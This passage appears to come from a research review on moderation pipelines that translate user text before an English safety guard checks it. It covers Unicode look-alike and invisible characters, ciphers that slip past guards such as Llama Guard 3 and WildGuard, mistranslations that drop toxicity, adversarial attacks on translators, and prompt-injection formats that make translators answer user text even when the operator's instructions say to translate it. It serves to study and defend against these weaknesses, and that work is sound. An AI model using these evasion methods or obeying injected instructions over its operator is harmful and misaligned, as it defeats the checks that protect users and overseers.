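| "fig" in the full-width letters of East Asian typing | Unchanged | Ordinary "fig" |
| "fig" with a Cyrillic "і" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
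| "fig" with an invisible character inside | Unchanged | Unchanged |

NFKC does not convert a Cyrillic letter to the Latin letter it resembles, because the two are separate letters from different alphabets. NFKC can also damage text, for example by turning "10²" into "102". The Unicode Consortium warns against applying the two compatibility forms, NFKC and NFKD, blindly to arbitrary text.

Look-alikes need a separate table, which the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) describes. To compare two words, a program computes a "skeleton" of each. In outline, it does the following:

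1. Split combined characters into their parts, as NFD does.
2. Remove invisible characters.
3. Replace every remaining character with the representative of its look-alike group.
4. Apply NFD again.

Two words X and Y are confusable if skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y). This test works well for spotting fake account names, but skeletons are meant only for comparison. The function turns the digit 1 into the letter "l", and it would turn the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the English word "cop". A translator that received skeletons would mistranslate ordinary Russian.

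A less strict check looks for words that mix alphabets. It catches "paypal" with one Cyrillic letter, but it misses a look-alike of "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic. Also checking for single-alphabet look-alikes would flag a large number of legitimate words, according to the Unicode Consortium.

Deleting invisible characters to protect the English guard would change the meaning of some Persian text. For example, one sequence of Persian letters means "names of", but with an invisible character in the right place, it means "a letter".

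Two clean-up tools can also produce different strings even when both follow Unicode data. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the blogger paultendo compared NFKC with the look-alike table of about 6,565 characters and found that they differ on only 31. For example, NFKC turns the long "ſ" of old printing into "s", while the look-alike table turns it into "f", so "ſun" becomes either "sun" or "fun".

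### From characters to tokens

After any clean-up, a tokeniser splits the text into the tokens that a model processes. Older translation systems had a fixed list of tokens and replaced anything else with a marker meaning "unknown". Many current language models instead break an unfamiliar character into bytes, the small units in which computers store text. This lets them represent any character, but the resulting tokens may have been rare in their training data.

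Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied four kinds of change that a human reader is unlikely to notice and described what each does to a model's input:

- Invisible characters become unknown tokens. Inside a word, they may also split it into shorter words.
- A look-alike letter turns a common word into a rare or unknown one.
- Characters that control direction can make the stored order differ from the displayed order. In one example, the screen showed an account number as 1234, but the French translation gave the stored number, 4321.
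- A backspace character can hide the character before it from the reader, while the model still processes both.

An invisible character inside "rosales", the Spanish word for rosebushes, could cause the tokeniser to split it into two other Spanish words, "rosa" ("pink") and "les" ("to them"). The translator could then produce a grammatical English sentence about something pink, and the guard would have no sign of the error.

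Suppose the target model's software removes invisible characters before tokenising, but the translator's doesn't. The guard then checks a sentence about something pink while the target model answers a question about rosebushes. This is a comprehension mismatch, and it would happen even if the translator and the target model were equally good at Spanish.

The opposite mismatch, where only the translator cleans the text, is less dangerous. The guard receives an accurate translation, while the target model may struggle with the original. An honest user might get a worse answer, but a harmful request is no more likely to succeed. Honest users do send such text, because words copied from a PDF often contain the joined "fi" character.

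The in-line arrangement removes most of these disagreements. Cleaning the text once and passing the result to every component would also remove them, except where the tokenisers differ.

### The history of the problem

Machine translation systems struggled with odd text well before anyone used them to translate input for chatbots. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) added errors to transcripts of TED talks and had several systems translate them into English. Some errors were artificial, and others were real misspellings taken from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays. The real misspellings replaced about 40% of the words in German and about half in Czech.

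The BLEU scores below, where higher is better, are for Nematus, a popular translation system of the time:

| Damage to the source text | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 29.7 |
| Real misspellings | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped in each longer word | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| All letters of each word shuffled | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Google Translate's score also fell, from 38.7 to 18.6, on German text with real misspellings. Running a spell checker first raised it to 25.0. In Czech, the spell checker made the translation slightly worse.

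The failed translations themselves are more relevant to moderation. Belinkov and Bisk gave the systems a scrambled German passage that a native speaker who had not seen it before translated without difficulty. Nematus copied most of the words into its English output unchanged. Another system produced a fluent but repetitive sentence about Cambridge University that had almost nothing to do with the original. An English guard behind Nematus would have received mostly scrambled German, while a guard behind the other system would have received a harmless sentence.

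These translators are nearly a decade old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current ones perform. Belinkov and Bisk also found that training a translator on several kinds of damaged text made it much more robust.

A human moderator would notice scrambled letters, but Boucher and colleagues showed that invisible changes do similar damage. Google Translate correctly translated "paypal" as "PayPal" in Russian, but it gave the Russian word for "dad" when one Latin "a" was replaced by its Cyrillic look-alike.

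The experiments used an automated search that tried up to five changes per sentence and needed only the system's output. They covered five open models and three commercial ones, on tasks that included translation and toxicity detection. All eight models were vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change. A single change could reduce performance significantly, and three were enough to break most of the models. The toxicity score of one mildly insulting sentence fell from 96.8% to 8.2% with no visible change to the text.

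They also foresaw the problem with translate-then-moderate pipelines, imagining a government that incites violence in a language a social media company's moderators don't speak. Invisible changes to the text could disrupt both the translation and the toxicity filter that the moderators would rely on.

Some changes also made the models take at least twice as long to run. If a translator times out on such a text and the pipeline then lets it through unchecked, the attack succeeds without a mistranslation.

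An attacker targeting a chatbot, though, also needs the target model to understand the request, and Boucher and colleagues didn't test whether it would. On a social platform, the intended reader is a person, to whom the altered text looks normal, but the same characters may confuse the target model. The main translation experiment by Boucher and colleagues also went from English into French, whereas a pipeline with an English pivot translates into English.

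### Encodings and ciphers

An encoding or cipher rewrites the whole text according to a rule. If each letter moves three places along the alphabet, "fig" becomes "ilj". In hexadecimal, a notation that programmers use for numbers, "fig" becomes "66 69 67". A person can't read either version without decoding it first.

Unicode normalisation doesn't help here. Both versions use only ASCII characters (the basic letters, digits and punctuation of English), and all four normalisation forms leave ASCII text, including "ilj", unchanged.

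Encoded text isn't in any language, so it's unclear what a translator should do with it. It may copy the text unchanged, as Nematus did with scrambled German. According to Boucher and colleagues, translation software may be designed to copy unknown words into the output. The guard then receives no English, so its verdict depends on how an English classifier handles gibberish.

If the translator leaves an encoded string unchanged, the in-line arrangement is little help when the target model can decode the string and the guard can't, as with a message that skips translation. A language model used as a translator might instead decode the string, giving the guard proper English to classify. The operator can't know which will happen without testing that particular translator.

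*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents PIAtlas, an October 2026 taxonomy of prompt injection that puts unusual characters and ciphers in the same class. Prompt injection is text that overrides the instructions an application or a user has given a model. PIAtlas has six classes, based on which part of the text an attacker changes to make the model comply. Its Obfuscation class covers text that is disguised but keeps its meaning. This class includes character perturbation, which covers look-alike and invisible characters, encoding, which covers ciphers, and language switching, which covers requests in another language.

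This grouping suits a translating pipeline. Damianakis and Psounis explain obfuscation by the gap between what defences inspect and what the model can read, which is close to a comprehension mismatch. They also separate tricks aimed at people from tricks aimed at models. They class hiding text from a reader through page formatting as delivery, and invisible characters that reach the model's input as obfuscation.

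PIAtlas excludes dedicated jailbreak benchmarks, so its counts don't show how common obfuscation is among harmful requests to chatbots. In its labelled injection data, only 4 of 252 obfuscated records had obfuscation as their only class. A test that only encodes a plain harmful request may therefore be easier for a guard to handle than the attacks in these collections.

### Did the guard read the request?

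The attack success rate doesn't show whether a guard passed an encoded request because it couldn't decode it (a capability failure) or because it decoded it and still returned "safe" (a policy failure).

To separate the two, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, examined the internals of two open guards, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard (7 billion). They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless English prompts on matching topics. Each prompt appeared in plain text and in 19 encoded conditions: 12 ciphers and byte codes, two changes of order, and five surface changes such as look-alike characters. A short sentence naming the encoding came before each encoded prompt.

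In plain text, Llama Guard 3 blocked 98 of the harmful prompts and 23 of the harmless ones, while WildGuard blocked 99 and 45. Both models blocked many harmless prompts, but these were hard to tell apart from the harmful ones because they covered the same topics.

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each blocked at most 2 of the 100 harmful prompts in any of the 12 ciphers and byte codes. Results for surface changes varied. Llama Guard 3 blocked 92 prompts with look-alike letters and WildGuard blocked 75. With invisible characters, they blocked 83 and 71. With full-width letters, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none. NFKC, a Unicode normalization form, converts full-width letters to ordinary ones, so an operator could probably fix WildGuard's failure on them with one line of code.

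#### A probe trained on plain text

The block rates show what the guards did but not what they had read. For that, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a guard's hidden state h at one layer and computes

score = w · h + b

They chose the probe's weights w and constant b so that harmful plain-text prompts scored higher than harmless ones, then applied the probe to encoded prompts without retraining it. If it still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, the guard has presumably recovered some of the same content. A probe retrained on encoded prompts could have learned any difference between the two sets, even if the guard had decoded nothing.

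Combining the probe with the guard's verdict gives four possible outcomes:

| | Guard blocks | Guard returns "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds harmful content | Correct block | Policy failure |
| Probe finds none | Reaction to the format | Capability failure |

There is also a fifth, "unmeasured", for conditions where the probe is too unreliable to support a conclusion. Most of the work was deciding which conditions belong there.

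#### Most of the findings disappear

An ordinary significance test suggested that the probe worked in 17 of the 19 conditions for Llama Guard 3 and 12 for WildGuard. Had Zhang and colleagues stopped there, they would have reported that both guards understood most of the ciphers and let the requests through anyway. They added four controls instead:

| Controls applied so far | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
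|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 | 12 |
| Comparison matched for length | 6 | 7 |
| Minimum score from undecodable conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Prompts the probe had not seen | 3 | 4 |
| Plain text with the same introduction | 3 | 3 |

The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74. Encoding preserves most of that difference, so a probe can appear to detect harmful prompts while using length alone.

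The minimum score was set two standard deviations above the probe's average AUC in conditions where the guard's base model, the general model it was built from, could not decode a single prompt. There were 12 such conditions for Llama Guard 3 and 14 for WildGuard. This control removed what had been the study's biggest finding, a shift cipher on which Llama Guard 3 seemed to understand and pass 77 of the 100 harmful prompts, because its base model couldn't decode any prompts in that cipher.

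The probe had never been trained on encoded text, but it had seen the same prompts in plain text and could recognise them. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues trained it on half of the prompts and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, across 200 random splits. The highest AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

The last control put the introductory sentence in front of plain text. WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless prompts that began with the introduction for the accent-mark condition, but only 25 of the harmful prompts actually encoded with accent marks. So its apparent policy failure in that condition, 56 per 100, was unreliable.

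#### What is left

After these checks, the policy failure remained only for text with invisible characters between the letters. Llama Guard 3 recovered the content but still returned "safe" for about 8 of the 100 harmful prompts, and WildGuard did so for about 7. Before the control for memory, the figures were 17 and 23. For look-alike letters, the estimates were 3 and 4, but the range across random splits included zero. The third condition only reversed the word order, which left each word readable, so Zhang and colleagues treated it as a control.

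Even the 8 and 7 need some caution. A prompt counted as "recovered" if its probe score was higher than that of 75% of the harmless prompts in the same condition, so about a quarter of prompts would pass even if the guard had recovered nothing. WildGuard let through 29 of the harmful prompts with invisible characters, and a quarter of 29 is about 7, the reported figure. Llama Guard 3 let through 17, and a quarter of 17 is about 4, half the reported 8. By this rough check, the case for a policy failure is reasonable for Llama Guard 3 and weak for WildGuard. Zhang and colleagues say this outcome is the most vulnerable to errors in their instrument. They also treat the figures as lower bounds, because a probe that can't rely on memory tends to miss some of the content.

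Block rates for the ciphers were near zero, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the guards could read them and don't claim that they couldn't. A linear probe at one layer and position can miss content that the guard represents in some other way.

The guards showed little sign of blocking text just because it looks strange. In the surviving conditions, at most 1 prompt per 100 was blocked without its content being recovered. This estimate is less reliable than the others because it used a more lenient threshold and a probe that had seen the prompts.

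### Different failures, different repairs

More training on verdicts won't fix a capability failure, because the guard can't read the text it is classifying. It needs a model that can, or a step that decodes the text first. Zhang and colleagues cite DecipherGuard, which decodes prompts before classifying them and fixes much of the problem. A guard with far less computing time than the target model may still be unable to decode some content.

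In a policy failure, the guard has already recovered the content, so more safety training or a lower threshold could help. If we take the figures for Llama Guard 3 at face value, 17 of the 100 prompts with invisible characters got through, and the guard had recovered the content of about 8 of those. A perfect decision rule would therefore catch about half of the 17. Catching the rest would require a guard that reads such text better, or simply a filter that removes the invisible characters, if the users' languages don't need them.

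However, this assumes that the guard could use the information the probe detected. A probe shows that information is present in the hidden state, but not that it can affect the verdict. Zhang and colleagues propose testing this by removing the relevant pattern from the guard's activity and checking whether the verdict changes, but they haven't done so yet.

They also used no translator or target model. In a pipeline, the translator handles the encoded text before the guard does, and might clean the text, copy it or lose its meaning. An operator can find out which by having someone compare the original, the translation and the verdict for each request that got through. Whether the guard failed to read the harmful meaning or failed to act on it matters only if that meaning is still in the translation.

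## Which harmful wording turns harmless in translation?

A request can lose its harmful meaning in translation even when it is spelled correctly and written in one language and its usual script. This can happen when the request uses slang, euphemisms or words with a local meaning, or when the translator makes the wording too polite. The target model is more likely to understand the original in some of these cases than in others.

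### Why the meaning disappears

The translator can mistranslate slang it has never learned. In Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, to "chope" a seat is to reserve it by leaving something on it. As with mixed-language text, a large target model is more likely than the translator to work out an unfamiliar word from context. But slang that is only weeks old, or used only by a small group, may be unfamiliar to both.

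A translator may take a euphemism literally if it consists entirely of common words. In Spanish, "está criando malvas" means that someone is dead, but a literal translation, "is growing mallows", would give the guard a sentence about gardening. Any good translator should handle this idiom correctly, and so should the target model. A phrase that a group invented to avoid moderators is harder to translate. The target model may still interpret it correctly if people have explained it online or if the request gives enough context. Otherwise, the model will answer the literal question and the attack will fail.

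Other words are harmful only in certain places, or when people use them about certain groups. The translator has to choose one English word, and if it picks the harmless sense, the translation gives the guard no sign of the other. The target model receives the original word, so it could still interpret the word either way, but it may have no more information about the speaker than the translator did.

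A translator can also understand abuse and tone it down, which is a milder version of the refusals that Bell and colleagues encountered. The target model will almost certainly understand the original, because it wasn't hard to translate. A more knowledgeable translator may not help, since the softening doesn't come from a lack of knowledge. Softening tends to affect tone more than content. A request for help poisoning a neighbour's dog is still plainly about that after the swear words are removed. Softening is therefore a bigger problem for platforms that moderate insults than for chatbots.

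All four causes lower t, the chance that the harmful sense survives translation. X-Guard's results imply that t averages about 0.6 over 132 languages, but they don't show how much each cause contributed. The AUC scores of Bell and colleagues don't show this either, since they combine every kind of translation error with the classifier's own errors. Bell and colleagues also cite a study of toxicity in comments translated from Portuguese into English, but a rate for one language pair is a poor guide to the rate for another. The clearest evidence on slang, euphemisms and local meanings is still individual examples rather than rates.

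### A call for killing in Burmese

The best-known example comes from Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). Reuters found a Burmese post from August 2017 that said, "Kill all the kalars that you see in Myanmar." "Kalar" is a pejorative for the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Facebook offered its users English translations of Burmese posts, and it translated this one as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

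An unfamiliar slur can't fully explain this error. If the translator had failed only on "kalar", the English would still have called for killing someone or something. A Facebook official told Reuters that the company's systems had difficulty with Burmese script because of the way fonts often render it, so the translator may have received garbled text. It may also have been bad at Burmese. A target model with reasonable Burmese would have understood the call for violence even without knowing the slur, because the verb for "kill" is an ordinary word.

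The slur is an example of a word with a local meaning. Facebook banned it in 2017 but later lifted the ban because the word also has a harmless sense.

Facebook said it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the case doesn't show that a moderation filter passed the post because of the translation. However, Chris Tun, a consultant who contacted Facebook for Myanmar's government in 2014, told Reuters that the company was unprepared for Burmese content and "We had to translate it into English for them." A reviewer who received only the English sentence about a rainbow would have had no reason to remove the post.

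Facebook first said that its translation team was working on accuracy. The next day it admitted that it had been too slow to act against hate speech in Myanmar, according to Reuters' *Facebook says it was too slow to fight hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). It then removed its Burmese translation feature, according to The News International's *FB removes Burmese translation feature after Reuters report*.

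Facebook also hired more Myanmar-language reviewers. It had 99 by November 2018, up from one in 2014, according to Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*. Facebook told the magazine that it had proactively found 63% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018, up from 13% earlier. This percentage excludes hate speech that Facebook never removed. *Facebook Fails to Detect Hate Speech Against Rohingya, Report Claims* (Strangio, 2022) reported that the watchdog Global Witness still called Facebook's detection of Burmese hate speech "abysmally poor" in March 2022.

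### Harmless text that looks dangerous

Translation can also make harmless wording look harmful. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) cites a press report of an arrest over an Arabic Facebook post. The post meant "good morning", but the translation read "attack them", an error that would lead a moderation pipeline to block a greeting.

These two kinds of error have different effects on a pipeline:

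| | Toxic translation | Harmless translation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic original | Faithful | Lost toxicity, so the guard may pass harmful text |
| Harmless original | Added toxicity, so the guard may block harmless text | Faithful |

In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues measured added toxicity in translations by Meta's NLLB model. They used the model to translate about 473,000 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", combined templates with nearly 600 descriptions of people. They then searched each translation for entries on a list of toxic words in that language. The lists came from *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which covers 200 languages.

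The share of translations with added toxicity ranged from 0% to 5% and was below 1% in all but 13 languages. The range stops at 5% partly because Costa-jussà and colleagues removed languages with higher rates, judging their word lists to be faulty. They also excluded languages such as Burmese and Tamil, in which the method couldn't reliably separate words.

Native speakers checked the sentences that the lists flagged in several languages. They found no false alarms in Spanish or Catalan, but 36% of the flags in Western Persian and 59% in simplified Chinese were wrong.

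Some of the toxic words were mistranslations, as when the English "gangly" became a Catalan insult. Others were hallucinations, meaning they corresponded to nothing in the original. To distinguish the two, Costa-jussà and colleagues estimated how much each translated word depended on the source sentence rather than on the words already generated in the translation. About 46% of the toxic words depended on the source enough to suggest mistranslation. The rest were more likely to be hallucinations.

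Across languages, the rate of added toxicity had almost no correlation (−0.06) with translation quality on a standard test. An operator therefore can't assume that a translator with a higher quality score will add less toxicity.

These figures are for translation out of English, not into it, so they are not false-positive rates for an English guard. They are more relevant to answers in the in-line arrangement, where any toxic word the translator adds after the last safety check would reach the user.

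The study also can't be used to estimate lost toxicity, which Costa-jussà and colleagues expressly left out of their definition. None of the English sentences counted as toxic under the word-list method before translation, though some expressed hatred of a group in ordinary words that aren't on any list. If a translator had changed "I hate" to "I like", the method would not have detected the change.

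### Keeping the toxicity in

Lost toxicity is also a problem for machine-translated safety tests like X-Guard's. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this when they built RabakBench, a safety benchmark in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

Chua and colleagues started with 1,341 Singlish texts. Most were comments from local web forums, some of them rewritten as requests to a chatbot. The other 293 came from an automated search for texts that existing guards misclassified, and a person filtered out any that didn't sound local. Three language models then labelled every text by majority vote. The researchers had chosen these models because their labels agreed best with those of six people fluent in Singlish.

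Before the texts were translated, participants in workshops for each language compared machine translations of 20 sentences, wrote their own versions where none was good enough, and voted for the best. In Chinese and Tamil they preferred a human version for 11 of the 20 sentences, and in Malay for 18, often because the human versions used colloquial spellings. GPT-4o mini then translated the full set. Its prompt included the most relevant of these examples and an instruction not to make the text more polite. Each translation kept the label of its Singlish original.

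In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (Ge, Chua and colleagues, 2025), people rated 200 translations of Singlish from 1 to 5 for how accurately they conveyed meaning and tone. The averages were 4.09 in Malay, 3.83 in Chinese and 2.49 in Tamil. Raters said the Tamil versions often softened insults and replaced rude forms with polite ones, even when the meaning was correct. Only two people rated the Tamil, and they were strict, giving even the human translations an average of 3.30. The researchers did not count how many translations had lost their toxicity.

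An automatic check missed the problem. Ge and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate the 20 workshop sentences into each language and back into Singlish, then measured how similar the result was to the original. Tamil scored highest, at 80.5 out of 100, against 80.1 for Malay and 77.1 for Chinese. One possible reason is that the model used the same prompt in both directions, so it may have put back some of the rudeness it had removed.

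People also soften text when they translate it, so a human translation may not convey the full force of an insult. Ge and colleagues noticed that the workshop volunteers, who came from public-sector organisations, translated with more restraint because harmful content made them uncomfortable.

### How guards scored on RabakBench

Chua and colleagues ran 13 guards directly on the four languages, without translating anything into English. These are the F1 scores of six of them, out of 100:

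| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |

The high scores are less impressive than they look. Since 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, a guard that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.766 and a recall of 1, so its score would be

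F1 = 2 × 0.766 × 1 / (0.766 + 1) = 0.87

None of the six does better than that in any language. F1 alone therefore doesn't show whether Qwen3Guard distinguishes harmful from harmless Tamil text or flags most Tamil text.

The very low scores are easier to interpret. WildGuard scored 2.3 in Tamil, which means it flagged only about 1% of the unsafe texts. Softened translations may explain some of those misses, but probably not many, since other guards flagged many of the same texts.

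Translating into English first should help a guard like WildGuard, which did well on Singlish but failed on Tamil. If the translation lost nothing, WildGuard's Tamil score might rise from 2 to about 79. Chua and colleagues didn't include a translation pipeline in their comparison, so their results support their advice to train on local languages better than their advice not to rely only on translation pipelines.

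RabakBench also shows that local expressions can be hard to label. Chua and colleagues say that people in Singapore often use a phrase about jumping onto the metro tracks to express frustration, and they criticise guards for treating it as a sign of self-harm. But their instructions to the labelling models list a sentence with the same phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts. Both readings are possible, and the phrase would remain ambiguous to the guard even if it were translated perfectly.

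### Small changes that mislead a translator

The errors described so far were accidental, but between 2018 and 2024 several research groups looked for small wording changes that would make a translator produce a chosen error. They mostly studied dedicated translation systems, so their results don't measure how vulnerable today's language models are.

In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018), attacks succeeded far more often at removing a word from the translation than at replacing it with a specific other word. Replacement succeeded even less often when the chosen word was an unlikely one. This is a problem for moderation because an attacker may only need to remove one harmful word.

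Later studies reported high success rates. Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, inserted a chosen keyword into the translations of more than 75% of sentences. But Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, showed that tests of this kind can count correct translations as errors. If the altered sentence contains the word "sleeping", the translation is right to mention sleep. In the five attacks they checked, 25% to 68% of apparent successes were invalid. Excluding these lowers one attack's success rate from 59% to about 33%.

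Wu and colleagues set a stricter test. The attack had to leave the chosen word in the original, keep the sentence fluent, and remove every dictionary translation of that word from the output. Against a standard translator, older methods succeeded 11% to 47% of the time, and a new one succeeded 73% of the time. The new method needed full access to the translator's internal calculations, which outsiders don't have for a commercial service.

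This stricter test resembles an attack on the side-branch arrangement, because the harmful word stays in the original but is missing from the translation. However, Wu and colleagues used English news sentences translated into Chinese and included no guard or target model, so their 73% isn't an attack success rate.

*A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) describes an attack closer to evading moderation. It changes the original text slightly so that a classifier assigns the translation to a different category. The categories tested included news topics, but not safe and unsafe requests.

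### Do the changes work on other translators?

Changes designed for one translator sometimes work on others. The classification study found its changes "moderately transferable" between translators, and *TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) also reports that such changes can degrade other translators' output.

*Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) measured how often changes to a sentence could make three commercial services translate a word as its opposite. The researchers trained copies of the services on their public output, at an estimated data cost of as little as $10, and used the copies to search for such changes. They found one for 77% to 87.5% of sentences, and 12% to 23% of those changes also worked on the real services. Multiplying the two rates for each service gives an overall success rate of about 10% to 19%.

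The same researchers found a phrase that, when added to test sentences, made one of the services omit both the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 cases. In a side-branch pipeline, this would work like Ptacek and Newsham's evasion attack. However, the test translations were from English into German, and the service may have changed in the years since.

An attacker can copy a translator only by seeing its output. Users of a side-branch pipeline never see the translation, which makes copying harder. But if the operator uses a commercial or open translator, the attacker doesn't need a copy, because they can send text to the same translator directly.

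## Can the text being moderated give instructions to the translator?

A message can confuse any translator, but if the translator is a general language model, the message can also contain instructions to stop translating and do something else.

Suppose an operator instructs a language model to translate every message into English, and a gardener sends a question in Spanish about weeds. The model should return the question in English, but it might return "Pull them out by hand and put down mulch" because its developers trained it to answer questions. The guard then checks gardening advice instead of the gardener's question.

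The gardener caused this failure by accident. An attacker can cause it deliberately by writing an instruction into the message, which is a form of prompt injection. The attacker may be someone other than the user. Google warns that people share malicious content with a user, who then unintentionally passes it to an AI tool. For example, the gardener might paste in a forum post that contains such an instruction.

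### One stream of text

A language model receives the operator's instructions and the user's text as a single sequence of tokens, usually in that order and separated by marker tokens, and predicts what should follow. Developers can train a model to prioritize the operator's instructions, but this is a learned tendency, so a request inside the user's text can still influence the output.

Using general models in this way is now common. The organisers of the 2025 WMT, an annual machine translation conference with a competition, prompted every language model with plain instructions, according to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025).

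A dedicated translation network has no such instruction channel. Its developers train it on sentences paired with their translations, so it should translate an instruction like any other sentence. Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, used the dedicated model mBART-50 to prepare their test questions because it has "no tendency to answer questions". X-Guard's translator is a retrained version of mBART-50. A dedicated network can still produce fluent nonsense, as one of Belinkov and Bisk's systems did with scrambled German.

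### Questions that the system should have translated

Sun and Miceli-Barone ran the first of two studies that measured this problem directly. They gave several families of language models 817 factual questions to translate, each once by itself and once after a sentence telling the model to answer the question instead. The models ranged from T5, a Google model from 2020, to Llama 2.

BLEU, the usual score for translations, turned out to be a poor way to detect failures. In one example, a good translation of a question about banned films scored 23, while an answer that reused most of the question's words scored 39. So Sun and Miceli-Barone counted how many outputs ended in a question mark:

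| Direction | No injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 90% | 63% |
| French to English | 93% | 73% |
| English to German | 73% | 49% |
| English to French | 74% | 55% |

These averages cover all the models tested in each direction, but the two sets differ slightly because the T5 models translated only from English. Models were more likely to answer a question written in English, even without an injection. The researchers suggest that text is more distracting when it is in the language a model handles best. This slightly favors an English pivot, since translating into English is the safer direction.

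Larger models were sometimes easier to divert. When translating from English into German or French, the GPT-3 models did best at the second or third of four sizes and much worse at the largest. Two later versions of the largest model reversed this trend. In Llama 2, a single example translation in the prompt prevented this trend. Some T5 models returned only blank spaces.

### The WMT 2024 test suite

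Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, tried five kinds of injection on the 2024 WMT entries, in every language pair. They used a test suite, which is a set of special-purpose sentences added to the competition's standard test. The first kind, the direct format, was the instruction from the earlier study. The second, the task switch, made the translation look finished and then set a new task. The third added a worked example of the new task to the task switch. The last two put both kinds of task switch into JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data.

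The researchers kept BLEU and the question-mark count and added more metrics. One checked whether each output was closer to the correct translation or to a set of possible answers. The OpenLID language identifier checked that the output was in the right language, and GPT-4o mini judged whether it was a translation, an answer or neither. These are the shares that it judged to be answers:

| Format | General models | Models tuned for translation | Commercial online systems | Other systems |
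|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 6% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| Direct | 46% | 26% | 14% | 22% |
| Task switch | 39% | 31% | 32% | 30% |
| Task switch with example | 36% | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| Task switch in JSON | 13% | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Task switch in JSON with example | 22% | 10% | 6% | 14% |

The general models gave answers nearly half the time under the direct format, even though their prompts contained four worked examples of translation. The online systems were strikingly robust against the direct format. Miceli-Barone and Sun say the same of every format, but under the plain task switch these systems gave answers about as often as the tuned models did.

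In the last column, which includes traditional translation networks, the judge counted 22% of outputs under the direct format as answers. This seems to conflict with the idea that dedicated networks can't follow instructions, but the group also includes systems of unknown design, some of which may be language models. Many of the group's outputs were also poor. Without any injection, the judge accepted only 62% as translations, so it may have mistaken some bad translations for answers.

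Miceli-Barone and Sun also write that the JSON formats confused systems into producing neither translations nor answers, but their judge's labels don't support this. The share of outputs that were neither hardly changed. Averaged over the four groups, the judge labelled 62% and 56% of the outputs as translations under the two JSON formats, compared with 41% and 39% under the plain versions.

For moderation, the test's biggest limitation is that it didn't include translation into English. Every language pair either started from English or didn't involve it.

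### Do better translators resist better?

Systems that translated better tended to resist injection better, but the link was weak. A BLEU score ten points higher was associated with an attack success rate only 1.6 percentage points lower, and translation quality accounted for about 14% of the variation between systems.

One likely reason for the link is that training on translations improves quality and also makes a model more likely to translate whatever it receives. Results from the general and tuned models support this explanation. The judge accepted 92% of the general models' ordinary outputs as translations and 93% of the tuned models', yet the general models gave answers far more often under the direct format, so the difference in training seems to matter more than the small difference in quality.

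Part of the link may also come from how attacks were measured. The attack rate combines several metrics and averaged 0.27 on questions that contained no attack. A poor translation can look like a successful attack because it has little in common with the correct translation.

### Have newer models fixed it?

All of those systems date from 2024 or earlier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, tested whether models follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's system message outranks the user's message. In one task, the system message ordered a translation of a maths problem from English into Spanish, and the user's text asked the model to solve the problem instead. The scores below measure overlap with a correct translation, out of 100:

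| Model | Order and problem in one message | Order in the system message | With the conflicting request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 73.9 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 76.9 | 79.8 | 29.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.0 | 59.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 75.0 | 75.3 | 58.4 |

Llama's score fell by 17.5 points in the middle column, even without a conflicting request. This may be because the model tends to solve a maths problem instead of translating it. Messages to a chatbot are mostly questions and requests, so a translator in a moderation pipeline would regularly run the same risk with honest users.

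Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, ran a similar test on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their translation task told the model to translate a passage into Korean, while a lower-ranking instruction asked it to answer a question about the passage. They divided each model's score with the conflict by its score without it:

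compliance rate = score with conflict / score without conflict

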